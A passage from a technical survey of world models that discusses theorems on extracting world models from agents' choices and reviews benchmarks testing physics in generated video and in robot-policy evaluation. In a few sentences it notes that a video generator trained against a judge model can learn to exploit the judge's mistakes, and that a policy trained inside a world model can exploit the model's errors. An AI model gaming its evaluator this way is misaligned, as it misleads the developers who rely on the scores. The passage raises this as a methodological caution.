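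The bound is still useful at a high failure rate if the goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but goals of depth 501 give the same guarantee as goals of depth 51 with δ = 0.

### Rare transitions

The guarantee is much weaker for rare transitions. The table assumes an agent with δ = 0.

| True probability P | Largest error at n = 51 | Error as a share of P | Depth needed for an error within 10% of P |
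|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 20% | 201 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 60% | 1,801 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 199% | 19,801 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 632% | 199,801 |

If the cup tips once in a thousand pushes, 25 pushes will probably produce no tips at all. The robot presses the left button at k = 0, and the estimate is zero. It would do the same for any probability up to about 0.027, so these choices can't distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one of one in forty. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with a limited depth or some failures need not learn every rare transition. (How well learned models predict rare events in practice is a question for a later section.)

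However, the bound limits the error of only one procedure, and other goals could reveal more. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin. An agent with δ = 0 and n = 51 must then choose correctly between tipping the cup on the next push and throwing ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00098. It must also choose correctly when the alternative is nine heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00195. If the tipping probability is 0.001, these two choices would show that it lies between those values. The assumption is very demanding here, because the agent must choose well between two tasks at which it will almost certainly fail.

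### Imperfect and short-sighted agents

Real agents are likely to fail completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound meaningless. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and queried them with a simpler version of the procedure. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 at goal depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155, probably because the agents themselves had learned little about the environment.

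The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works even when agents are somewhat incompetent. But these agents planned with a learned transition model from the start, so the experiment is not evidence that agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one. The extraction procedure used only the choices the agents made with that model, and had no access to the model itself.

A second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To act optimally, such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the desired states at the next step. Its choices are compatible with an environment where every action has the same effect and any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1, so no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from its policy. When goals span several steps, the agent has to weigh repeated chances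 against each other, and its choices depend on how large the probabilities are.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. It first allows agents to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that pressed either button with equal probability would always do at least half as well as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The new bound is looser. For 25 pushes and δ = 0, it allows an error of 0.18 when P is 0.5, up from 0.1, and 0.066 when P is 0.001.

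The second extension, to partially observed environments, is less significant than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually push an upright cup 25 times, perhaps without noticing, so its only decision is which button to press first. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead, since an agent that can't tell any states apart can then be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. It is therefore still an open question what a robot with an ordinary camera must know about the weight of a cup.

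Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The tester can ask the robot to choose between tipping the cup on one push and keeping it upright for s pushes in a row. If P is 0.1, an optimal robot prefers the single tip once s reaches 22, which places P between about 0.099 and 0.103. This is more precise than counting tips in 25 pushes, and it needs a depth of only 45. Rare transitions are still hard to measure this way. If P is 0.001, the robot switches only when s reaches 6,905.

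### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that must cope with changes to their environment, rather than reach many goals in a fixed one. The agents are told what has changed and must decide well without further practice. In the paper's example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

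The theorem covers changes that reset or shift any variable in the environment, and random mixtures of such changes. If an agent decides optimally under all of them, the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its payoff can be worked out from its decisions. The method again looks for switching points, which here are the mixtures at which the best decision changes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, losing at most a small amount of expected payoff, the recovered probabilities are approximate, and the method may miss weak causal links.

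The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average. A more important restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. The result therefore covers tasks like diagnosis but not pushing a cup, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases.

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting in this way requires strictly more knowledge than reaching many goals. The amount of coffee in a cup affects the cup's weight, but a transition function that predicts both for the next moment doesn't record which one causes the other. A robot can plan with that function as long as nothing else changes. If someone glues a lead disc under the cup, the robot needs to know that the added weight doesn't mean there is more coffee to spill.

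### Recoverable, represented or used

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true in the sense that any method that produces a general agent's policy must also produce the information in a world model. But a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Zhu is more cautious, writing that effective decisions *often* require an agent to capture relevant aspects of the environment implicitly.

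They also argue that the activations must encode the model, since the activations determine the policy. But a probe may still fail to find it, because the extraction combines answers to many hypothetical goals for each transition, whereas the probing definitions in the previous section require a simple function of the activations. Conversely, an agent with a good model but a poor planner may fail at so many goals that its choices reveal little about the model, while a probe would still succeed.

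The theorem establishes more than either regulator theorem, because the extracted probabilities must match the real environment and don't depend on how an observer interprets the agent. A doorstop fails the theorem's test because it can't pursue any other goal on request. The theorem doesn't refute Brooks where robots have a few fixed behaviours and can keep checking the world. It applies when an agent must choose well among long sequences of events before seeing how any of them turn out.

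The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is harder to defend for real environments. The extraction needs a fresh upright cup for every trial, but a broken cup can't be restored. The theorem doesn't cover irreversible transitions like this one, although they are often the ones a robot most needs to predict correctly.

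## Testing generated video against physics

Everyday scenes such as kitchens and streets don't have explicit rules as a board game does, so a tester can judge a video generator only by the pixels it produces. Most of the common scores for video compare those pixels with real footage but don't check whether the events shown could happen.

### What the common scores compute

Three of the scores compare a generated frame with the real frame it should match.

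- *PSNR*, the score used earlier for rollouts, is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error between corresponding pixels, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
- *SSIM*, or structural similarity, slides a small window over both frames and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it.
- *LPIPS*, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both frames to an image-recognition network and measures the distance between the resulting activations. This matches people's sense of similarity better than pixel differences do.

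Two others compare a whole set of generated material with a set of real material. *FID*, the Fréchet inception distance, computes a network's features for every image, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set, and takes the distance

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the features. *FVD*, the Fréchet video distance, does the same with features of whole clips.

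All five metrics can give an impossible video a good score. Suppose a ball that covers 0.1% of the picture should fall but hovers instead. The frame is wrong only where the ball is and where it should be, which is 0.2% of the pixels. If those pixels are off by half the brightness range, the MSE is 0.0005 and the PSNR is 33 dB. A video in which the ball falls correctly but the whole picture is too bright by 5% of the range gets a worse PSNR of 26 dB. FID ignores the order of frames, so a film of a cup shattering gets the same FID when played backwards. FVD accounts for order, but it compares collections of videos and doesn't measure whether a clip follows from its own first frame.

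In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) gave the video generator Runway Gen 3 a scene in which a burning match is about to touch water in a glass. Every frame of the generated video looks sharp and realistic, but a candle appears from nowhere as the flame meets the water, and the match lights it.

### Comparing with a film of the real event

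Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ to catch physical errors in generated video. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model receives either three seconds of film or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds. A program then marks the pixels where something moves and compares the generated video with the real one on four measures: where motion happens, where and when it happens, where and how much of it happens, and the mean squared error (MSE) between pixel values.

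The first three measures divide the overlap between real and generated motion by their union. If the real and generated motion each cover 1,000 pixels and share 600, the result is 600/1,400, or 0.43. Two real takes of the same experiment reach only about 0.68 on average, because dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice. The generated video therefore scores 0.43/0.68, or 63% of what is achievable. The test has no human baseline, and a score of 100 means that a generated video matches the real one as well as a second real take does.

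The score measures how closely a generated video resembles one particular film. A ball that falls at constant speed crosses the same pixels as one that accelerates, so a video of it loses no points on the first measure. A video that shows a different but equally possible outcome loses points on all four measures. None of the measures tests whether energy or momentum is conserved.

The films and prompts also had flaws. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant motion, such as a rotating apparatus, in 59. Some prompts described the wrong event. Correcting these flaws and scoring each video separately changed the ranking of six models considerably (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 means no change).

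Two recent papers report scores on the corrected test. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives a video generator extra slots that hold a JEPA's forecast of the scene's future, and updates those slots alongside the video. *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged but plans one short event at a time, checks whether it happened, and regenerates the clip if it didn't.

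| Model | From one image | From three seconds of film |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, 16 billion parameters | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, 64 billion parameters | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with registry | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| The same, choosing among ten attempts | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 36.4 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax H3 with event planning | 38.4 | 47.4 |

Small differences between scores in different papers mean little. The registry paper lists MiniMax H3 at 39.8 and 37.7, several points from Liu and colleagues' figures in both columns. With one image as input, longer prompts alone raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score by about seven points, more than the registry did. Commercial models can also change without notice. On the original test, with the same prompts, Rädsch and colleagues measured 42.8 for OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026.

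To find out what kinds of failure led to the low scores, Liu and colleagues compared 100 videos from each of two generators with the real films. Most failures were missing or replaced events rather than slightly wrong speeds or positions. In one video, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel moved back onto the table.

### Asking people or another model

People who know how things normally behave can judge a generated video without a recording of the correct outcome. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 350 prompts from areas such as driving, robotics and human activities. Each prompt is a text, plus a starting image for models that accept one. Raters give up to three points for following the text, up to two for general quality, and one for each of five laws the video obeys: nothing moves without a force, solids keep their shape and mass, liquids flow naturally,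 objects don't pass through each other, and gravity holds.

The human baseline is 70%, the rate at which raters agreed with one another on which of two videos was better. A perfect automated judge could therefore not match a single rater's choices much more often than that.

The 14 models in the study, most of them now superseded, did worst on solids. On average, solids kept their shape and mass in only 57% of videos, and in 76% no objects passed through each other. The other three laws held in at least 90% of videos, but those rates overstate how well the models did, because a video with no liquid in it can hardly break the law about liquids. More recently, adding the registry raised both the physics score and the total score for all four generators that its developers tested, although two of them then followed instructions less well.

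The study also shows that a model's general quality is a weak guide to how well its videos follow physics. Li and colleagues compared their ratings with VBench, a widely used set of quality measures. The two agreed fairly well on which models produced better-looking frames (a correlation of 0.69), but much less on physics (0.28).

Human rating is slow, so Li and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, which takes in video and text, to imitate their raters. Its average scores ranked the 14 video generators almost exactly as people did, though it scored 13 of them too high. It was much less reliable on individual videos, getting 24% to 30% of the physics judgements wrong, depending on how it was prompted, while GPT-4o got 36% wrong. A model like this can help compare video generators, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular video is physically possible.

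Larger judges have the same weakness. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in a video, but only 64.6% of those about its physics. Newer models may do better, but changing the judge makes old and new scores hard to compare. Developers also use judges to train video generators, as Li and colleagues did. A generator trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a different judge should test it.

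### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test infants by showing them an impossible event, such as a toy passing through a wall, and measuring whether they look at it longer than at a possible one. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. Its 1,416 computer-generated videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other.

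For a network that predicts video, surprise is its prediction error. The tester cuts the video into short overlapping windows, has the network predict the later part of each window from the earlier part, and compares the prediction with the actual later part. The network passes if its error is larger for the impossible video than for the matching possible one.

The videos come in sets of four to rule out a shortcut. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick blocking it, and then either goes straight on or changes direction. Going straight on is impossible with the brick, and changing direction is impossible without it. A network that gives a high surprise score to every change of direction will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, which is no better than chance.

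People judged 96% of the videos in the main set correctly. The best predictive network, V-JEPA 2, reached 58%, and the best language model with video input, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 56%. Guessing would score 50%. The model scores overstate typical performance, because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result over many settings. An earlier V-JEPA scored 98% on the original IntPhys test, which had simpler scenes, but this success did not carry over to realistic scenes. Both results date from 2025, and newer versions of these models may score higher.

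A low score may have causes other than a failure to model physics. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, and some networks can process only 16 frames at a time, so they may lose information about the object. Prediction error also rises for anything hard to predict, such as leaves in the wind, whether or not the event is physically possible. The test covers only recognition, so a network that can detect an impossible event could still be unable to generate a possible one.

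### Measuring the law itself

On 8 October 2026, Gao and colleagues reported a physics test that takes measurements from the generated video. They gave eight models the same starting images and descriptions for 40 experiments and had each model generate four videos per experiment. Software then tracks the objects and checks a relationship that holds whatever the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. Two pendulums with lengths L₁ and L₂ should have periods T₁ and T₂ that satisfy (T₁/T₂)² = L₁/L₂. A video with a 20% error in the relationship being checked receives half marks, and one with a 40% error receives a third.

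The final score also depends on a consistency score C, from 0 to 100, which a vision-language model gives for whether the required objects and events are visible and continuous. With P as the physics score, the total is

0.15 C + 0.85 P if C is at least 80, and 0.15 C otherwise.

Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. CogVideoX 1.5, the oldest model, came last with 18.81.

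The physics measurements seem sound. Simple animations that obey the laws scored 97.5 on average. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of generated videos, the measurements agreed with a human rater's ordering 52% of the time, compared with 43% for a vision-language model judging physics directly and 57% for a second person. All three figures are low partly because a tie counts as agreement only if both sides call it a tie. The cut-off for consistency is the weak point. A video with perfect physics gets 97 points if C is 80 but about 12 if C is 79, and the vision-language model that judged physics poorly also assigns C.

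The models do worst on changes of state. Averaged over all eight models, the published scores are about 20 for melting and freezing, 28 for falls, throws and collisions, and 68 for liquids at rest and floating objects. In the hardest experiment, a floating block of ice melts with a stone frozen inside. The water level should drop, because the stone displaces less water after it sinks than it did while the ice held it up. No model scored above zero for physics on this experiment. By contrast, every model scored at least 93 for water standing at equal heights in connected vessels, where the correct result is still water.

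Low scores for melting are partly due to missing events, as in Liu and colleagues' review. In one MiniMax video, the ice never melted. The free-fall videos fail more clearly at physics. According to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), a Chinese press report on the test, they averaged 98.75 for consistency and 13.88 for physics. The balls stayed visible and moved smoothly, but in the examples shown they fell at a nearly constant speed instead of accelerating.

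The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a broader ranking on 24 November 2026, according to 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026). It tested 16 video models on 1,113 items covering 14 abilities. Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, averaged 48.7, and open models averaged 30.3. The best open model, MiniMax H3, came eighth. The academy listed spatial reasoning, physical laws, cause and effect, and the mechanics of constrained poses among the weak areas. The overall scores cover more than physics, so they aren't comparable with Gao and colleagues' score. The academy also develops models and presented some at the event where it announced the ranking.

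### Scale, data and the objection to pixels

These failures can be interpreted in two ways. The optimistic view, which Motamed and colleagues lean towards, is that a network can't keep improving at predicting video without learning how things fall and collide, much as language models learned grammar by predicting text. More data and larger models should then fix most errors. The sceptical view is that a model can make a video look real just by reproducing common visual patterns, and that it can't separate causes from correlations by watching without acting. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's early description of Sora as an implicit physics simulator with LeCun's view that generating pixels is different from having a causal model.

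Scores have risen. On the original Physics-IQ, the best score in January 2025 was 29.5 for models given a film clip and 22.8 for models given a single image. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 59.7 and 43.8. Developers have adopted the test as a target and learned to write better prompts for it, so some of this rise may not carry over to other scenes. But the newest models also did best on Gao and colleagues' 40 new experiments, which is evidence against the claim that training on video teaches no physics.

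It is less clear that size is responsible. Quadrupling the parameters of Cosmos 3 raised its score by 5.4 points when it started from one image and by 1.6 when it started from film. Adding the registry raised the scores by 6.3 and 3.1 points, with only 0.45% more parameters. Further training of one smaller generator on the same videos without the registry changed almost nothing. This suggests that training on pixels alone leaves out something useful. The JEPA behind the registry also learned by watching, so these results don't show that a network must act to learn physics.

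Video generators already capture some of the physics missing from their videos. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a separate world model to steer an existing generator and choose among its attempts. This raised the original Physics-IQ score for generation from film to 62.0, almost seven points above the previous best. A generator that only sometimes produces the right continuation is still unreliable for planning, but part of the problem is how its outputs are selected.

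Better training data can help a model with some kinds of scene but not others. Gao and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 and VBVR-Wan2.2, a version trained further on synthetic reasoning videos. The score for the reflection of light rose from 0 to 96 with the further training, but the score for a bouncing ball fell from 86 to 0. The overall score rose by only two points. Each experiment used four videos, so any single result is uncertain, but the model seems to have learned particular kinds of scene more than general laws.

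The trend therefore partly supports the optimistic reading. Newer models produce the right kind of event more often, and that improvement will probably continue. Exact quantities, which a robot needs to catch a falling cup, are improving more slowly. On free fall, the oldest model in Gao and colleagues' test scored 18 and the best scored 35, and about 15 points of each score came from consistency alone. Whether more training will make the quantities accurate depends on whether models learn the rule or just more examples of it. Controlled tests on unseen speeds and combinations, discussed under accuracy outside the training data, can examine this more directly.

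## Testing a model by acting in it

The most direct test of a world model is to make decisions with it and check how they turn out in the environment, because accurate predictions and realistic videos don't guarantee good decisions. The weakest tests compare a few actions from one state. Stronger tests run whole policies in the model. The most demanding tests use the model to plan, or to train a policy that must then work in the environment.

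### Several actions from one state

An action-branching test returns the environment to the same state several times, takes a different action each time, and compares the results with the model's predictions. Suppose a gentle push moves the cup 5 cm and a firm push moves it 20 cm. One model predicts 10 cm and 12 cm, and another predicts 12 cm and 27 cm. The first has the smaller average error (6.5 cm compared with 7 cm), but it predicts that pushing harder adds only 2 cm, when it adds 15 cm. The second predicts this difference exactly. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the differences between outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. They consider responding correctly to actions a strong candidate for the minimum requirement for a world model used to make decisions.

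A model whose predictions change with the action may still predict the action's effects incorrectly. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models for robots. In one test, a model generates videos from the same starting image under three different instructions and is scored on how much the videos differ. The text-controlled version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 scored highest, but it was second-worst at making the robot arms in its videos follow the recorded paths. Ctrl-World, which receives the robot's actual commands, followed the paths most accurately but ranked eleventh for difference between videos.

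Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, turns branching into a multiple-choice question. The model gets a short history and five action sequences, four of them similar and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and a program picks the sequence with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the true environment, so it can compute

normalised regret = (best return − return of the chosen sequence) / (best return − return of the random sequence).

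In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Choosing the second-best sequence loses 348 of the 587 points between the best and the worst, a regret of 0.59. The regret is this high because the arm reaches the button in that sequence but barely presses it. Random guessing would still pick the best sequence one time in five, so Reka also reports how far the predicted rewards were from the true ones.

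The action sequences are fixed in advance, which makes this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop version of Reka's protocol, a trained policy acts in the true environment but receives only the frames that the world model predicts. If the policy normally earns a reward of 200 and earns 150 under these conditions, the model's score is 0.75. In environments with random events, the model receives the real history at fixed intervals, because otherwise it would be penalized for reasonably predicting a different random outcome. The test also needs a competent policy, since one that acts at random earns the same reward whatever frames it receives.

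### Measuring whether a model ranks policies correctly

Robot developers often have several versions of a policy and want to know which is best. Trials on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluation of the robot model OpenVLA, which took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. A world model could replace many of these trials if policies that succeed more often in the model also succeed more often in reality.

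Two measures are common. The Pearson correlation shows how close the relationship between real success rates xᵢ and predicted ones yᵢ is to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relationship. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how costly the mistakes in the ranking are. For each policy, it finds all the policies that the model puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success among them, and averages these numbers over the n policies:

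MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · [the model orders i and j wrongly],

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Here are four policies and two models:

| | Real success | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Policy B | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| Policy C | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Policy D | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Average error | | 25 points | 5 points |
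| Pearson correlation | | 0.999 | 0.923 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |

Model X overestimates every success rate by at least 20 points but ranks the policies correctly. Model Y's estimates are much closer on average, but it ranks B and C in the wrong order. The real success rates of B and C differ by 0.10, so each policy contributes 0.10 to the sum, and Model Y's MMRV is 0.20/4 = 0.05.

A developer choosing between B and C should use Model X. But if the robot needs a success rate of 80% before it can work near people, a developer relying on Model X would approve policy D, which actually succeeds only 70% of the time. Neither measure reveals this error, because adding the same number to every prediction doesn't change the correlation or the ranking. Researchers should therefore also report the average error, which does reveal it.

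Both measures are also unstable when there are few policies or the policies are about equally good. Yu and colleagues define MMRV using differences in rank instead of differences in success, so their values aren't comparable with those from the formula above.

### Robot policies in a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes the best-documented test of this kind. Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. The policy receives the first images and an instruction and outputs the robot's next movements. Veo generates the images that should follow, the policy responds to those, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then judge from the video whether the policy completed the task.

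The team compared eight versions of a Gemini robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in Veo and on real robots. The tasks included moving toy fruit and packing a lunch bag, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Predicted and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low, the opposite of Model X's error. With 80 trials, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so even the real tests can't reliably rank policies that are only a few points apart.

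The researchers also tested unfamiliar situations. They edited the first frame to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then built the same scenes in reality. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

For the policy that had performed best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the soft toys would matter least, the cloth more, and the new object most. The MMRV across these conditions was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because with only four points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time. All five policies that the researchers compared on new objects did badly, so there was little difference between them for Veo to detect.

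The videos also showed why the best policy failed. Asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a familiar object. A developer could respond by collecting more training data with unfamiliar objects, but would not know to do so from the success rate alone.

For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with hazards such as knives, hot objects or full glasses, and kept only those where the danger depended on what the robot did. An instruction to pour bleach on an electronic device is unsafe under any policy, so a filter can reject it without a simulation. But "pick up the bottle" is ambiguous when there are several bottles and one is dangerous, and only a rollout shows which one the policy picks. The team found potentially unsafe behaviour this way and reproduced examples of it on real robots.

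Searching for hazards is a good use of an imperfect model, because engineers can check each alarm in a controlled setting. Missed hazards are harder to deal with because they raise no alarm. Confirmed alarms show that the method finds some dangerous behaviour, but to estimate how much it misses, engineers would also have to run real tests of scenes that looked safe in the model.

WorldGym also evaluates policies inside a world model. According to Yu and colleagues, it reports how success in the model correlates with real success, but gives only qualitative evidence that the model follows actions and produces faithful rollouts.

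### What makes a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the robotics company GigaAI, studied which features make a world model useful for evaluating policies. Their benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recordings of real robots performing eight tasks. About half show people steering the robot, and the rest show policies controlling it, including failed attempts.

The study also drew on a public competition with more than 100 teams. The researchers collected 324,000 generated video segments and joined them in groups of 20 to 30 to make complete episodes, for a total of about 11,000 to 16,000. Three people scored each episode from 0 to 3. An episode with the right outcome scores 3 if the video is also accurate and 2 if it contains distortions or unrealistic contacts. An episode with the wrong outcome scores 1 if the video is stable and 0 if it isn't.

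Under this scale, a low-quality video of the right outcome scores higher than a clean video of the wrong one. The scale is also stricter than comparing success rates. If a policy succeeds in five of ten real trials and the model predicts success only in the other five, the predicted success rate is correct even though every individual prediction is wrong. Some of these mismatches may not come from errors in the model, because a real robot does not always get the same result from the same starting position.

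Ma and colleagues found that the best evaluators followed the robot's actions consistently over long rollouts, and that short-term visual realism mattered less. Training on general video helped, as long as later training on robot data added precise control without erasing what the model had already learned. They used these findings to build GigaWorld-1, trained on more than 12,000 hours of data, and report that it agreed with real outcomes 14.9% better than strong competing models did. They designed both the benchmark and the model, so a similar result on someone else's robots would be more convincing.

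### Visual quality and usefulness

*WorldArena* compares each model's video scores with how well the model generates training data, evaluates policies and plans actions. The overall video score averages 16 measures, from sharpness to how closely the robot arm follows its recorded path. The benchmark uses simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

The video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on generated data, and 0.360 with success at planning. The last two figures are very uncertain because they come from only six models. With so few, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a strong positive relationship or a clear negative one. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, which people rated highest, were not among the six. The result therefore supports the claim that video scores can't replace task tests, but it can't be used to estimate how weak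 the link is.

To plan, a model generated a video of the task, a second network converted the video into motor commands, and the simulated robot carried them out. WoW, the best planner overall, succeeded 20% of the time at adjusting a bottle and 21% at pressing a bell. TesserAct reached 35% on the bell but only 1% on the bottle. π0.5, an ordinary robot policy trained on real demonstrations, reached 77% on the bottle and 66% on the bell. When π0.5 was trained on 25 of WoW's videos instead, it reached 71% on the bell, slightly more than with real data, but only 45% on the bottle.

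The benchmark WorldLens, from 2025, likewise tests driving models on more than the appearance of their videos.

*WorldArena 2.0*, by Shang, Tang and colleagues, followed in May 2026 and added the most demanding kind of test. The researchers trained π0.5 by trial and error inside seven world models, then measured its success in the original simulator. During training, a separate reward model scored the robot's progress from the predicted frames. The table shows success at pressing the bell with three kinds of reward model: a small network trained for the purpose, a general vision-language model, and a measure of how similar the scene looks to the goal.

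| Training environment | Trained network | Vision-language model | Similarity to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| OpenSora | 56.3% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67.4% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| The simulator itself | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

With the trained network as judge, policies that practised only on WoVR's predictions improved about 72% as much as policies that practised in the simulator. On the bottle task, the best world model was Ctrl-World, and practice in it gave about 66% of the improvement that the simulator gave.

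They don't show that the predictions were accurate everywhere. As Reka points out, an agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid the situations where the model is wrong, so its return stays high although the model is unreliable. (Training can also have the opposite effect and lead a policy to exploit the errors, which the next section covers.)

Success in simulation was also a poor predictor of success on a real robot. Shang and colleagues used six models to plan, and to generate training data, for pouring water and wiping a table. The models' rankings in two simulators were similar to each other but much less similar to their rankings on the real robot. TesserAct did best in one simulator, with success rates of 34% as a data source and 38% as a planner. On the real robot, its data produced no successes in either task, and its plans worked 30% of the time in one task and never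 in the other. CogVideoX was almost useless in that simulator but reached 50% on one of the real tasks. The published real-robot rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten trials each, so some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

### Errors from the rest of the pipeline

These tests measure a whole pipeline, so a fault in another part can look like a fault in the world model. In the table above, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was 11 points better than OpenSora when the rewards came from the trained network and about a point worse when they came from the vision-language model. With only one source of rewards, the benchmark would have produced only one of these rankings, and that ranking would have looked like a fact about the world models.

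The same problem affects policy evaluation. In the first *WorldArena*, five versions of π0.5 acted inside Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and a vision-language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Success rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in the simulator, and rates in Cosmos less strongly, but both were consistently too high. Shang and colleagues suggest that the world models had learned too much from successful recordings, which would make them show success when an attempt should have failed. The rates would also be too high if the vision-language model judged too leniently. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people watch a sample of the videos, or test the judge on real recordings whose outcomes they know.

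In planning tests, the robot can also fail because the network that turns video into motor commands turns a correct video into the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues add that when a test reports a correlation, the choice of policies matters. Almost any model can distinguish an excellent policy from a useless one, so a high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies differ widely in skill.

### Questions about the whole environment

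The tests described so far examine models that developers built to predict video or rewards. They don't suit a language model, which has no separate world model to run a policy in. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure that works for any agent, including a person. The agent first explores an environment with no reward or goal, and may reset it as often as it likes. It then faces a changed version of the environment with an explicit task, and is judged only on its behaviour there.

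They use this to ask questions whose answers depend on the environment's rules as a whole rather than on any one sequence of events, such as whether a certain state is reachable at all. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants, and three tasks for each:

- *Masked frames.* The agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
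- *Change detection.* At some point, one of the rules changes. The agent has to report when this happened, and a late answer earns less.
- *Planning.* The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without being able to reset.

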